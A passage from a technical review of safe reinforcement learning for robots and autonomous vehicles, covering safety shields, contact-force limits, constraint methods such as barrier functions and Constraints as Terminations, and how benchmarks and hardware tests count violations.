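where V̂ is the share of runs that failed in the previous round. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures and 0.0002 after a round in which 1% of runs failed. If more than 3% failed, it is negative, so no action passes and the robot takes the least risky one it finds. A short record can mislead this rule. A robot that fails in 3% of runs has a 54% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure, and it takes about 100 such runs to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 3%.

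Training can also make the safety mechanism intervene less often. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each intervention, which helped in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor tests. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the size of the penalty hard to choose. In a simulated task where a robot must reach the right button among moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy avoided interventions above all else and its performance dropped sharply.

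They propose to replace risky actions before an emergency stop becomes necessary. Each action lasts several time steps, and a shield checks before every step that the robot could still stop safely afterwards. Their addition works as follows:

1. When the policy proposes an action, the program simulates the whole action, followed by a stop.
2. It checks whether the robot could meet any position that an obstacle might reach in that time.
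3. If so, it changes the action. *Proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes. *Proactive projection* looks for the furthest point on the straight line to the planned position that the robot can reach without a possible collision.
4. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot carries out a neutral one, such as staying where it is.
5. The shield keeps checking every step and stops the robot if necessary.

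In a simulated task where an arm reaches for targets near a person, the shield alone intervened in 2.5% of steps after training. Both additions reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement didn't reduce the reward, and projection reduced it only slightly. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff also tried a Lagrangian method with a cost for each intervention, but even after extensive tuning, it failed to learn a policy that both performed well and triggered few interventions.

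Replacement was less effective in four navigation tasks from Safety Gym because random sampling often found no action that passed. Projection greatly reduced interventions in all four tasks but slightly lowered the reward.

The 0.25% figure includes only emergency stops, not the actions that the program changed in advance. The early check is stricter than the shield because it covers the whole action and so has to allow for more movement by the obstacles. It can change an action that the shield would never have interrupted. This makes the robot's movements smoother but doesn't necessarily give the policy more freedom.

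Later work has tried to recover the performance lost to safety mechanisms. The training method in *SAGE* did so without relaxing the filter, and reduced the share of dropped payloads from 37.4% to 20.8%. *X-Safe* (2026) uses action masks for robot arms and reports a much smaller loss of performance than earlier safeguards caused. Its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to nearly static scenes, so it doesn't cover scenes where a person is walking around.

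### Stopping before contact

Like Kiemel and Kröger's braking check, Thumm and Althoff's shield permits a movement only if the arm could still stop in time, here before a person could touch it. Thumm and Althoff tested it on a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a desk, using recorded movements of a person walking up to the desk and working there.

With random targets, the arm without the shield had a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs. With the shield, it had none. Both versions reached the target in about 65% of runs. In another 10% of the shielded runs, the person walked into the stopped arm. The remaining runs ended when time ran out, usually because the person blocked the way to the target.

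In a second test, the person always stood on the arm's shortest path to the target. Without the shield, the arm collided in almost every run during the first half of training and in about 25% of runs later, and it never learned to reach the target. With the shield, it learned to go around the person. A collision ended the run, so the shield gave the policy more time in each run to find a way around.

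### Touching people at harmless speeds

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, also allows contact under certain conditions. The latest revision appeared in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, its second part now includes the former specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, and recognises three ways for people and robots to work together:

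- **Hand-guided control**, in which a person leads the robot by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring**, in which the robot stops before a person can reach it, as in Thumm and Althoff's shield.
- **Power and force limiting**, in which the robot may touch a person if the contact stays within certain limits.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so designers of domestic robots can't simply rely on these rules.

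In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) built a shield for power and force limiting based on the final draft of the second part. The draft limits force, pressure and energy, and distinguishes contact where the person can move away from contact where the robot clamps them against something. In a clamped contact, the limits apply to both the initial impact (the first half second) and the lasting pressure afterwards.

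The permitted energy E determines the permitted speed v through E = ½mv², where m is the mass with which the arm acts at the point of contact. For a contact with a hand and a mass of 4.26 kilograms, which Thumm and colleagues calculated for one position of their arm, the limits give these speeds:

| Contact with a hand | Energy limit (joules) | Highest speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt part | 0.49 | 0.48 |
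| Sharp edge, hand free | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| Sharp edge, hand clamped | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The limit for the blunt part comes from the draft, and the limits for sharp edges come from separate injury studies. The draft also has a simpler rule that treats any contact with a blunt robot moving below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, the same mass has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which is above the draft's own limit of 0.11 joules for the face. Thumm and colleagues argue that the simpler rule doesn't guarantee safety for every robot.

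Their shield predicts which parts of the body the arm could touch and whether it could clamp them. It rules out clamping if, for example, the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or the arm is moving away from the table. It then slows the arm only as much as the relevant limit requires. They compared it with other methods on 30 recordings of people working at a table, for example stacking blocks. The results table shows how much of its planned path the arm covered, relative to an arm without a safety mechanism. The last column refers to a proof under Thumm and colleagues' assumptions.

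| Method | Share of path covered | Provably safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | yes |
| Limit energy, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | yes |
| Limit energy by type of contact | 92.6% | yes |

Both stopping methods prevent the arm from hitting anyone while it moves, but the one with better predictions gets almost nine times as much done. Allowing limited contact instead of stopping also changes what counts as safe. A worker may not want a robot to touch them at all, even if the contact can't hurt them.

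On a real robot arm, limiting energy by type of contact achieved 93.7% of the unrestricted performance, while stopping at the last moment achieved 55.9%. Thumm and colleagues also measured clamping forces for four tool shapes and five parts of the body, and none exceeded its limit. However, they assume that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. Their energy calculation uses only the robot's speed, so it doesn't cover someone who swings an arm into the robot. The robot arm in their comparison also followed a fixed path, so the results don't show how well a policy would learn under these limits.

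Learned policies can work with contact limits too. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) trains one policy for a humanoid robot under force limits that change every five seconds. An operator can then use the same policy with a low limit for a hug or a higher one for helping someone stand up. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which is about industrial assembly rather than contact with people, sets a high force limit while the arm moves freely and lowers it as the measured contact force rises.

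### When more caution makes a robot less safe

The argument for caution is that some mistakes are worse than others. If a collision is as bad as 10,000 unnecessary stops, it makes sense to stop whenever the risk of a collision is above 0.0001, even though almost all of those stops will be unnecessary. This reasoning is sound as long as stopping is itself safe.

Stopping often isn't safe, as the earlier examples of a car in a motorway lane and an arm in the path of a ball show. In the button task, touching a button can change it from permitted to forbidden, so even a stopped robot can be in violation, and Thumm, Pelat and Althoff had to leave the buttons out of their shield. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep pressing, so Thumm and colleagues added a reaction that responds to measured contact within a tenth of a second.

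Caution about one constraint can also make violating another more likely. With one setting of Objective Suppression, the simulated ant hit fewer obstacles but collapsed more often. Likewise, a filter that makes robots swerve away from people may make them drop what they are carrying. Counting only collisions would miss both problems. Redundant constraints can cause such overcaution by accident.

Safety interventions can help or hinder learning. Theile and colleagues' robot arm learned very little when a safety program replaced every forbidden action with standing still, while Thumm and Althoff's arm learned to get around a person only when it had a shield. A robot that has rarely been near danger may also handle it badly later. For example, the balancing cart's backup policy seems to have failed in situations where it had little practice. Simulation is a good place to get that practice because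 failures there hurt nobody.

A safety mechanism should therefore compare the risk of a proposed action with the risk of its replacement, which the switching rule for backup policies doesn't do. If a car brakes whenever a proposed action's risk exceeds 0.02, it will reject an action with a risk of 0.03 even when braking has a risk of 0.05 because another vehicle is close behind.

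## Tests on robots and in driving

Only tests can show whether a safety mechanism is cautious enough for its job, but a test can easily make a robot look safer than it is. The number of violations depends on what the testers count, how long they run the robot and how many times they repeat the training.

### What a sound test reports

A sound test reports the violations of each constraint separately, because a car with two collisions and ten lane departures has the same total number of violations as one with ten collisions and two lane departures. The cost-N score in Yao and colleagues' study shows how far the worst cost is from its limit, but not which cost that is.

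Violations during training matter whenever a robot learns on real hardware. OpenAI's Safety Gym therefore scores algorithms on both the cost of the final policy and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The severity of violations also matters, but counting each contact as 1 gives a touch at 0.1 metres per second the same cost as an impact at 1 metre per second, which has 100 times the energy.

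The intervention rate, which is how often a safety mechanism overrules the policy, shows how much of the safety comes from the policy itself. A test should also count runs that end with neither success nor a violation, because a car that never pulls out into traffic avoids collisions without completing its task.

The number of runs limits what a test without failures can prove. If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance that 50 independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% for p = 0.058. After 50 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. After n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a tester needs 300 runs to show a rate below 1% and 3,000 to show one below 0.1%.

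Suppose a robot has six constraints. If it broke none of them in 50 runs, the 6% bound applies to the chance that it breaks at least one in a run. But if it broke some, and the tester wants a separate bound for each constraint with 95% confidence that all six bounds are correct, the bound for a constraint it never broke rises to about 9%.

More test runs of a trained policy only measure that policy more precisely. To learn about the algorithm, a tester has to repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the network's initial parameters and the random choices during training. This mattered a lot for the balancing cart, where some backup policies were far safer than others.

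### What the benchmarks count

Many studies compare algorithms on shared sets of simulated tasks. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, is one of the most widely used. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses two groups of its tasks. In the speed tasks, a walking robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed threshold. In the navigation tasks, a robot must avoid several kinds of hazard, such as pitfalls, fragile vases and moving obstacles, and all of them count towards a single cost limit of 10 per run.

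*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) offers 72 predefined tests with eight types of robot, including arms, a drone and walking machines. In one test, "Goal_Drone_8Hazards", a drone must fly to a series of goals while avoiding eight hazards. All eight hazards impose the same requirement, to stay out of danger zones, so the test is of little use for studying conflicts between different requirements.

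| Benchmark | Events that add cost | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed | exceeding a speed threshold | one requirement |
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | touching or entering several kinds of hazard | one shared limit in the tests by Li, Kooij and Spaan |
| GUARD | touching or entering hazards | usually one kind of hazard per test |
| SafeBench | collisions, leaving the lane | separate in Zhou and colleagues' tests |
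| MetaDrive (driving) | collisions, traffic-rule violations | heavier penalty for collisions |

Merging is a choice, since a simulator knows which event occurred and a program can easily record each kind separately.

Zhao and colleagues compared seven safe learning methods with TRPO, an algorithm without safety constraints. They set every cost limit to zero, but Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian methods rarely reached zero cost. The ranking depended on the robot. Methods that correct each action after the policy chooses it did well on robot arms, where Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward. On walking robots, especially the four-legged ant, these correcting methods worked badly and the Lagrangian methods were safest. One of the correcting methods assumes that the cost changes linearly with the action, which was accurate enough for a drone and a three-joint arm but not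 for the ant.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the fixed hazards with "ghosts" that slowly chase the robot. Most methods then looked safer, which they interpreted as resilience to harder constraints. But they divided each method's cost by TRPO's cost, and TRPO's cost rose sharply. If TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 20 and a safe method's from 5 to 8, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the safe method has 60% more violations.

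### Eleven constraints on a walking robot

Few studies have put as many constraints on a real robot as *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. An operator gives the robot a direction and a speed, and the robot has to follow them over rough ground without a camera.

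Earlier policies of this kind often needed ten or more reward terms, each with its own weight. Kim and colleagues use three, which reward following the command, saving torque and moving smoothly, and they turn everything else into constraints. The table shows the constraint limits for Raibo, their reference robot, and its average costs in simulation after training.

| Constraint | What the cost measures | Limit | Result |
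| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint position | share of joints outside the range | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Joint velocity | share of joints outside the range | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Joint torque | share of joints outside the range | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Body contact | share of steps in which anything but a foot makes contact | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Body height and tilt | share of steps outside the range | 0.025 | 0.009 |
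| Gait | share of feet out of step with the pattern | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Unwanted body motion | average speed in directions not commanded | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Slipping | average speed of the contact points (m/s) | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Foot clearance | average peak height of a step (m) | at least 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Foot height | average height of the highest foot (m) | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Symmetry | difference between mirrored movements | 0.1 | 0.07 |

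Some of these constraints, such as those on gait and symmetry, concern the style of walking more than safety. The limits on joint velocity and torque come directly from the robot's description file.

The training method adds a logarithmic barrier for each constraint to the expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log\big(d_i - J_i(\pi)\big)$$

The barrier falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit. In the policy step, it gives cost i the weight 1/(t(d_i − J_i)). With t = 100, this weight rises from 0.01 to 1 as the margin d_i − J_i shrinks from 1 to 0.01. A Lagrange multiplier has to build up over many updates, but this weight responds immediately to the current margin. It also stays small for constraints that the robot meets easily, so a designer can leave all eleven constraints on for every robot.

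The logarithm has no value once a cost exceeds its limit, and an untrained robot exceeds several. Kim and colleagues therefore set a temporary limit before each update:

$$d_i^{\text{temp}} = \max\big(d_i,\; J_i + \alpha\,d_i\big)$$

If the real limit is 2.5, the current cost is 40 and α is 0.02, the temporary limit is 40.05. This limit falls as the cost falls. GUARD includes an older version of the barrier method, which did worst among the methods that GUARD classes as Lagrangian. GUARD's cost limit of zero may be part of the reason, since it leaves a barrier no margin.

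A weakness of the temporary limit is that the weight doesn't keep growing while a cost is above its real limit, as a multiplier would. The margin is then always αd_i, so the weight stays at 1/(tαd_i), or 0.2 in the example (leaving aside some rescaling of the estimates). The test results are consistent with this. When Kim and colleagues made either α or t ten times as large, which cuts the weight to a tenth, unwanted body motion settled at 0.44 or 0.45, well above its limit of 0.35. When they made t ten times smaller, the robot met every limit with a wide margin but followed its commands less well. The same settings, t = 100 and α = 0.02, worked for all seven robots.

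More constraints also require more computation. With Constrained Policy Optimization, update time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, while with the barrier method it hardly grew. For ten constraints, Kim and colleagues compared ten separate cost critics with one network that has ten outputs. The shared network had a tenth of the parameters and cut the critics' computing time from 0.56 to 0.23 seconds, but its prediction errors were slightly larger.

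### What the constraints cost, and what the robot did outdoors

Kim and colleagues compared their policy for Raibo with one trained on twelve carefully weighted reward terms. In the first comparison, the constrained policy followed commands less accurately, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.36, because the two policies used different formulas for the tracking reward. When both used the same formula, the errors were 0.37 and 0.36 and the torques were similar, so the constraints themselves barely reduced performance.

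The constraints also made it easier to switch robots. With the settings for Raibo, the twelve-term method produced a poor walk on ANYmal C, a robot with twice the mass and differently shaped legs, whereas the constrained method worked well. In a separate exercise, an engineer had to stop a simulated robot from slipping, touching the ground with its body and falling out of its gait. This took nine rounds of adjusting reward weights but only three rounds of adding constraints. One exercise is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the general argument against penalty weights, because an engineer can understand a limit such as "at most 0.1 metres per second of slip" before training starts.

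The real robots ran a "student" policy that had learned to imitate a "teacher" policy. The teacher learned in simulation under the constraints, with perfect knowledge of the terrain and the friction. The student used only the robot's own sensors, and its training had no constraints. A student that imitates imperfectly may break limits that its teacher keeps, so the measurements on hardware matter.

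Two robots, Raibo and the smaller Mini-cheetah, walked over stairs, loose planks, leaves with hidden obstacles and a moving cart. Raibo ran at 2 metres per second on grass and climbed a slippery slope of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor data outdoors and checked the three constraints that its sensors measure directly. The costs were 0.007 for joint position, 0.001 for velocity and 0.002 for torque, all far below the limit of 0.025.

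These costs are averages over twelve joints, however, so a cost of 0.007 means that 0.7% of all joint readings were out of range. Depending on how often the violations coincided, at least one joint was out of range for between 0.7% and 8.4% of the time, or about ten seconds to two minutes out of 25 minutes. The limit would allow one joint to be out of range 30% of the time. That may be fine for a preferred range of movement, but a limit that protects a motor should hold at every step, as it does for the commanded movements in Kiemel and Kröger's action space. The cost also doesn't show how far the joints went beyond their ranges.

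The other eight constraints have not been checked on hardware. Measuring slip or foot clearance outdoors would take extra instruments, and without them the robot can't detect a violation or react to it.

### Constraints as terminations

A simpler way to train walking robots under many constraints is *Constraints as Terminations*, or CaT, which Elliot Chane-Sane and colleagues published in 2024. It needs no multipliers and no cost critics. At each step, the program turns every violation into a probability of losing all future reward, and uses the largest of these probabilities:

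$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \, \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Big)$$

Here c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, c_i^max is a running estimate of the largest recent violation of that limit, and p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for this constraint. The learning algorithm multiplies all later reward by 1 − δ, so the simulated run can continue.

Suppose p_i is 0.2 for both joint velocity and torque. If the velocity violation is half its recent maximum and the torque violation is a quarter of its own, the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. δ is the larger, 0.10, so the robot loses a tenth of its expected future reward. For a dangerous contact, the designer can set p_i to 1, so that a severe violation removes all of that reward.

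Dividing by the largest recent violation makes radians and newton-metres comparable. But because the formula takes the maximum, the torque violation causes no extra loss at this step, and would cause none even if it doubled. The robot benefits from reducing it only at other steps, if it is the worst violation there. The formula also sets no limit on the expected total cost, so a designer can't specify an acceptable violation rate and has to adjust p_i instead.

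Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo, a real four-legged robot that had to cross obstacles. The bicycle robot's designers use a cruder form of the same idea that ends the run at the first violation.

### One cost for every accident

Li, Kooij and Spaan tested their method, COX-Q, on driving as well as on Safety-Gymnasium. COX-Q is an off-policy method, which means that it keeps learning from stored steps of earlier policies and so needs less new driving. But such methods often explore without regard to cost. COX-Q chooses each exploratory action as follows:

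1. Several reward critics and cost critics evaluate the action that the current policy would take.
2. The program looks for a small change to this action that would increase an optimistic estimate of the reward.
3. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, it adjusts the direction of the change so that, by the critics' optimistic estimates, the reward doesn't fall and the cost doesn't rise.
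4. It shortens the change if the average predicted cost would otherwise exceed the limit. With a predicted cost of 6, a limit of 10 and a change that would add 8, it makes half the change.

This control depends on how accurately the critics estimate cost. In the navigation tasks, collisions were rare in the data, and the critics underestimated the cost early in training. The robots exceeded their cost limit during that time, and COX-Q's exploration made little difference.

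The driving tests use SMARTS, a simulator in which other cars react to the learning car. The car has to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left at a crossroads or a T-junction without traffic lights. It chooses its acceleration and steering rate every quarter of a second. It earns one point per metre and 30 points for reaching its goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each carries a penalty of 10 and ends the run.

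The table shows the results of 2,000 test runs per scenario for COX-Q and two competing off-policy methods. Training events are unsafe events during learning.

| Scenario and method | Training events | Test collisions | Left the road | Out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking, CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 7 | 1 |
| Overtaking, ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 3 | 887 |
| Overtaking, COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 4 | 0 |
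| Crossroads, CAL | 739 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossroads, ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| Crossroads, COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| T-junction, CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 0 | 17 |
| T-junction, ORAC | 3,837 | 28 | 5 | 86 |
| T-junction, COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 0 | 5 |

When overtaking, ORAC had about as few collisions as COX-Q but ran out of time in 44% of runs. CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios but more collisions afterwards. COX-Q is therefore a better choice than CAL for learning in a simulator, but on a real road the choice would depend on how long the car drives after training.

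None of the policies came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01 per run. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10, so the limit allows one in 1,000 runs, or two in each column of 2,000 tests. COX-Q had 103, 14 and 21 unsafe events. Li, Kooij and Spaan chose such a low limit to make the car reduce its cost as far as possible.

Li, Kooij and Spaan trained each policy once, with the same seed for every method, because training took so long; on Safety-Gymnasium, they used ten seeds. The 2,000 test runs measure how these particular policies drive, but another seed might reverse the order of the methods. At the crossroads and the T-junction, chance in the test runs could by itself explain why COX-Q had fewer collisions than ORAC, but not why it ran out of time less often. The ORAC in the table is their own implementation, with their own type of critic, because the original code was not available.

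The shared cost hides differences between the methods. At the crossroads, SACLag, an older Lagrangian method, had 53 unsafe events, 18 of them serious rule breaches such as driving on the wrong side. COX-Q and CAL had no such breaches. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it penalizes hitting another car no more than driving off an empty road. The test results list the events by type, but the training figures combine them.

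Li, Kooij and Spaan tried giving collisions a higher cost than other events. The car then learned to drive off the road for the lower penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. This is an argument against unequal weights within a single cost, but not against separate costs. If leaving the road had its own limit, the car couldn't drive off it to avoid the higher collision cost. None of the alternatives they describe includes separate limits.

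They also tried costs based on the time to collision. These sped up learning at first but led to worse final policies than the simple cost of 10, possibly because such measures cover only certain kinds of danger.

### Separate critics for a racing car

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, treat two dangers to the car's stability separately. The car may spin or slide if either its yaw rate or its sideslip angle gets too large. The yaw rate ω is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. The sideslip angle β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves.

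The limit on the yaw rate follows from the grip of the tyres:

$$|\omega| \le \frac{\mu g}{u}$$

where μ is the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity and u the speed. With μ = 1, the car may turn at 0.49 radians per second when it drives at 20 metres per second, but only at 0.25 when it drives at 40. The sideslip limit depends on the angle at which the rear tyres reach their greatest sideways force.

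The cost starts before the car reaches a limit. With h as the remaining margin, it is

$$c = \max\big(-(\dot h + \alpha h),\; 0\big)$$

which is the amount by which the car breaks the condition for a control barrier function. If the margin is 0.1 radians per second and α is 1, the margin may shrink by 0.1 per second. If it shrinks by 0.3, the cost is 0.2, although the car is still within its limit.

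Each limit has its own threshold, multiplier and pair of cost critics. The program uses the higher prediction of each pair, to guard against underestimates, and penalises the policy only when this prediction exceeds the threshold. The policy also receives a racing line that a conventional program computed in advance. During the first 200,000 training steps, it earns reward for following this line at the recommended speeds. In the last 50,000, the target speed becomes the car's top speed.

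Leng and colleagues trained the method, TraD-RL, with five seeds on a simulated Formula E track in Berlin and tested it there and on a track in Modena. They divided the number of violations by the lap time. The table shows the Berlin results and, in the last column, the Modena lap times.

| Method | Berlin lap (s) | Yaw-rate violations | Sideslip violations | Modena lap (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
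| Model predictive control | 64.2 | 8.98 | 1.93 | 56.4 |
| SAC-Lag | 104.6 | 7.74 | 0.91 | 50.1 |
| TraD-RL | 53.9 | 17.39 | 5.13 | 45.5 |
| TraD-RL without the two constraints | 46.1 | 19.23 | 10.01 | 41.1 |

The constraints added 17% to the lap time in Berlin and 11% in Modena. They roughly halved the rate of sideslip violations on both tracks, but the rate of yaw-rate violations fell by only about 10%.

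Dividing by lap time makes the constrained car look better because its laps take longer. Multiplying the averages by lap time gives roughly 940 yaw-rate violations per lap in Berlin with the constraints and 890 without them. In Modena, the figures are about 780 and 790. The yaw-rate constraint therefore did almost nothing to reduce violations per lap, while sideslip violations per lap still fell by about 40% on both tracks. Combining the constraints into a single cost might have hidden this difference.

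SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method with limits on the same two quantities, had the fewest violations per second in Berlin but took almost twice as long per lap. Slowing down relaxes the yaw-rate limit, so a car can meet it without learning to corner better. SAC-Lag also lacks the racing line, and TraD-RL was just as slow without it, so the constraints alone don't explain SAC-Lag's slow laps. Leng and colleagues did not compare separate critics with a merged one, so their results don't show how much the separation helped.

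They state that the method reduces unsafe states but doesn't rule them out at any given step. Hundreds of violations per lap are hard to reconcile with the word "constraint". A racing team might accept them if the car stays on the track, but a passenger car would need a stricter method.

### What carries over to real machines

The racing car's speed may depend partly on its simulator. Leng and colleagues use a linear tyre model, in which the sideways force keeps growing with the slip angle. In real tyres, the force reaches a maximum and the tyre then slides. The simulated car can therefore take corners at speeds that might send a real car off the track. The fastest laps, those without constraints, probably benefit most from this error.

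A simulator can also make a task too hard. Cars in SMARTS change lanes instantly and without indicating, which Li, Kooij and Spaan blame for the many collisions during overtaking. Real drivers usually give some warning, so a policy might do better with them. On the other hand, the cars in the three scenarios all follow programmed driving styles, and the racing car drives alone. Huang and colleagues tested compliance with traffic rules on recordings of real motorway traffic, but recorded drivers don't respond to the tested car.

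Sensor errors are easier to simulate. When Leng and colleagues added strong random noise to the racing car's observations, its average lap time in Berlin rose from 53.8 to 57.2 seconds and sideslip violations fell from 5.22 to 3.87 per second. They attribute this to more cautious driving. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it averages out over a few steps. If a camera consistently placed the edge of the track half a metre too far out, the car would run off the road in every corner.

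Delay is harder to average out. The racing program takes about 75 milliseconds to process its observations and 1.4 milliseconds to choose an action. At its average speed in Berlin, the car travels 3.3 metres in that time. Leng and colleagues say they have not yet tested sensor delay, steering and brake response, or changes in friction. The car's map reaches only 30 metres ahead, but stopping from its average speed would take about 79 metres even at the simulation's maximum deceleration of 12 m/s², so it couldn't stop in time for an unexpected obstacle.

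Kim and colleagues prepared their robots for such errors by randomly varying sensor noise, motor friction, ground friction and control delay during training. This probably helps explain why their policies worked outdoors without further training. ATACOM's air-hockey policy, however, rarely scored on the real table until it had trained there. Moving a policy to a real robot can reduce its performance without making it less safe, or the reverse, so testers have to measure both.

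Hardware tests with several constraints are still rare and short. Of the studies in this section with detailed measurements, only the one by Kim and colleagues used a real machine, and it checked three of eleven constraints for 25 minutes. A robot that doesn't fall in 25 minutes could still have a true rate as high as one fall every eight minutes, at 95% confidence. To show that it falls less than once in 100 hours, testers would have to let it walk for about 300 hours without a fall, and start again whenever they changed the policy.
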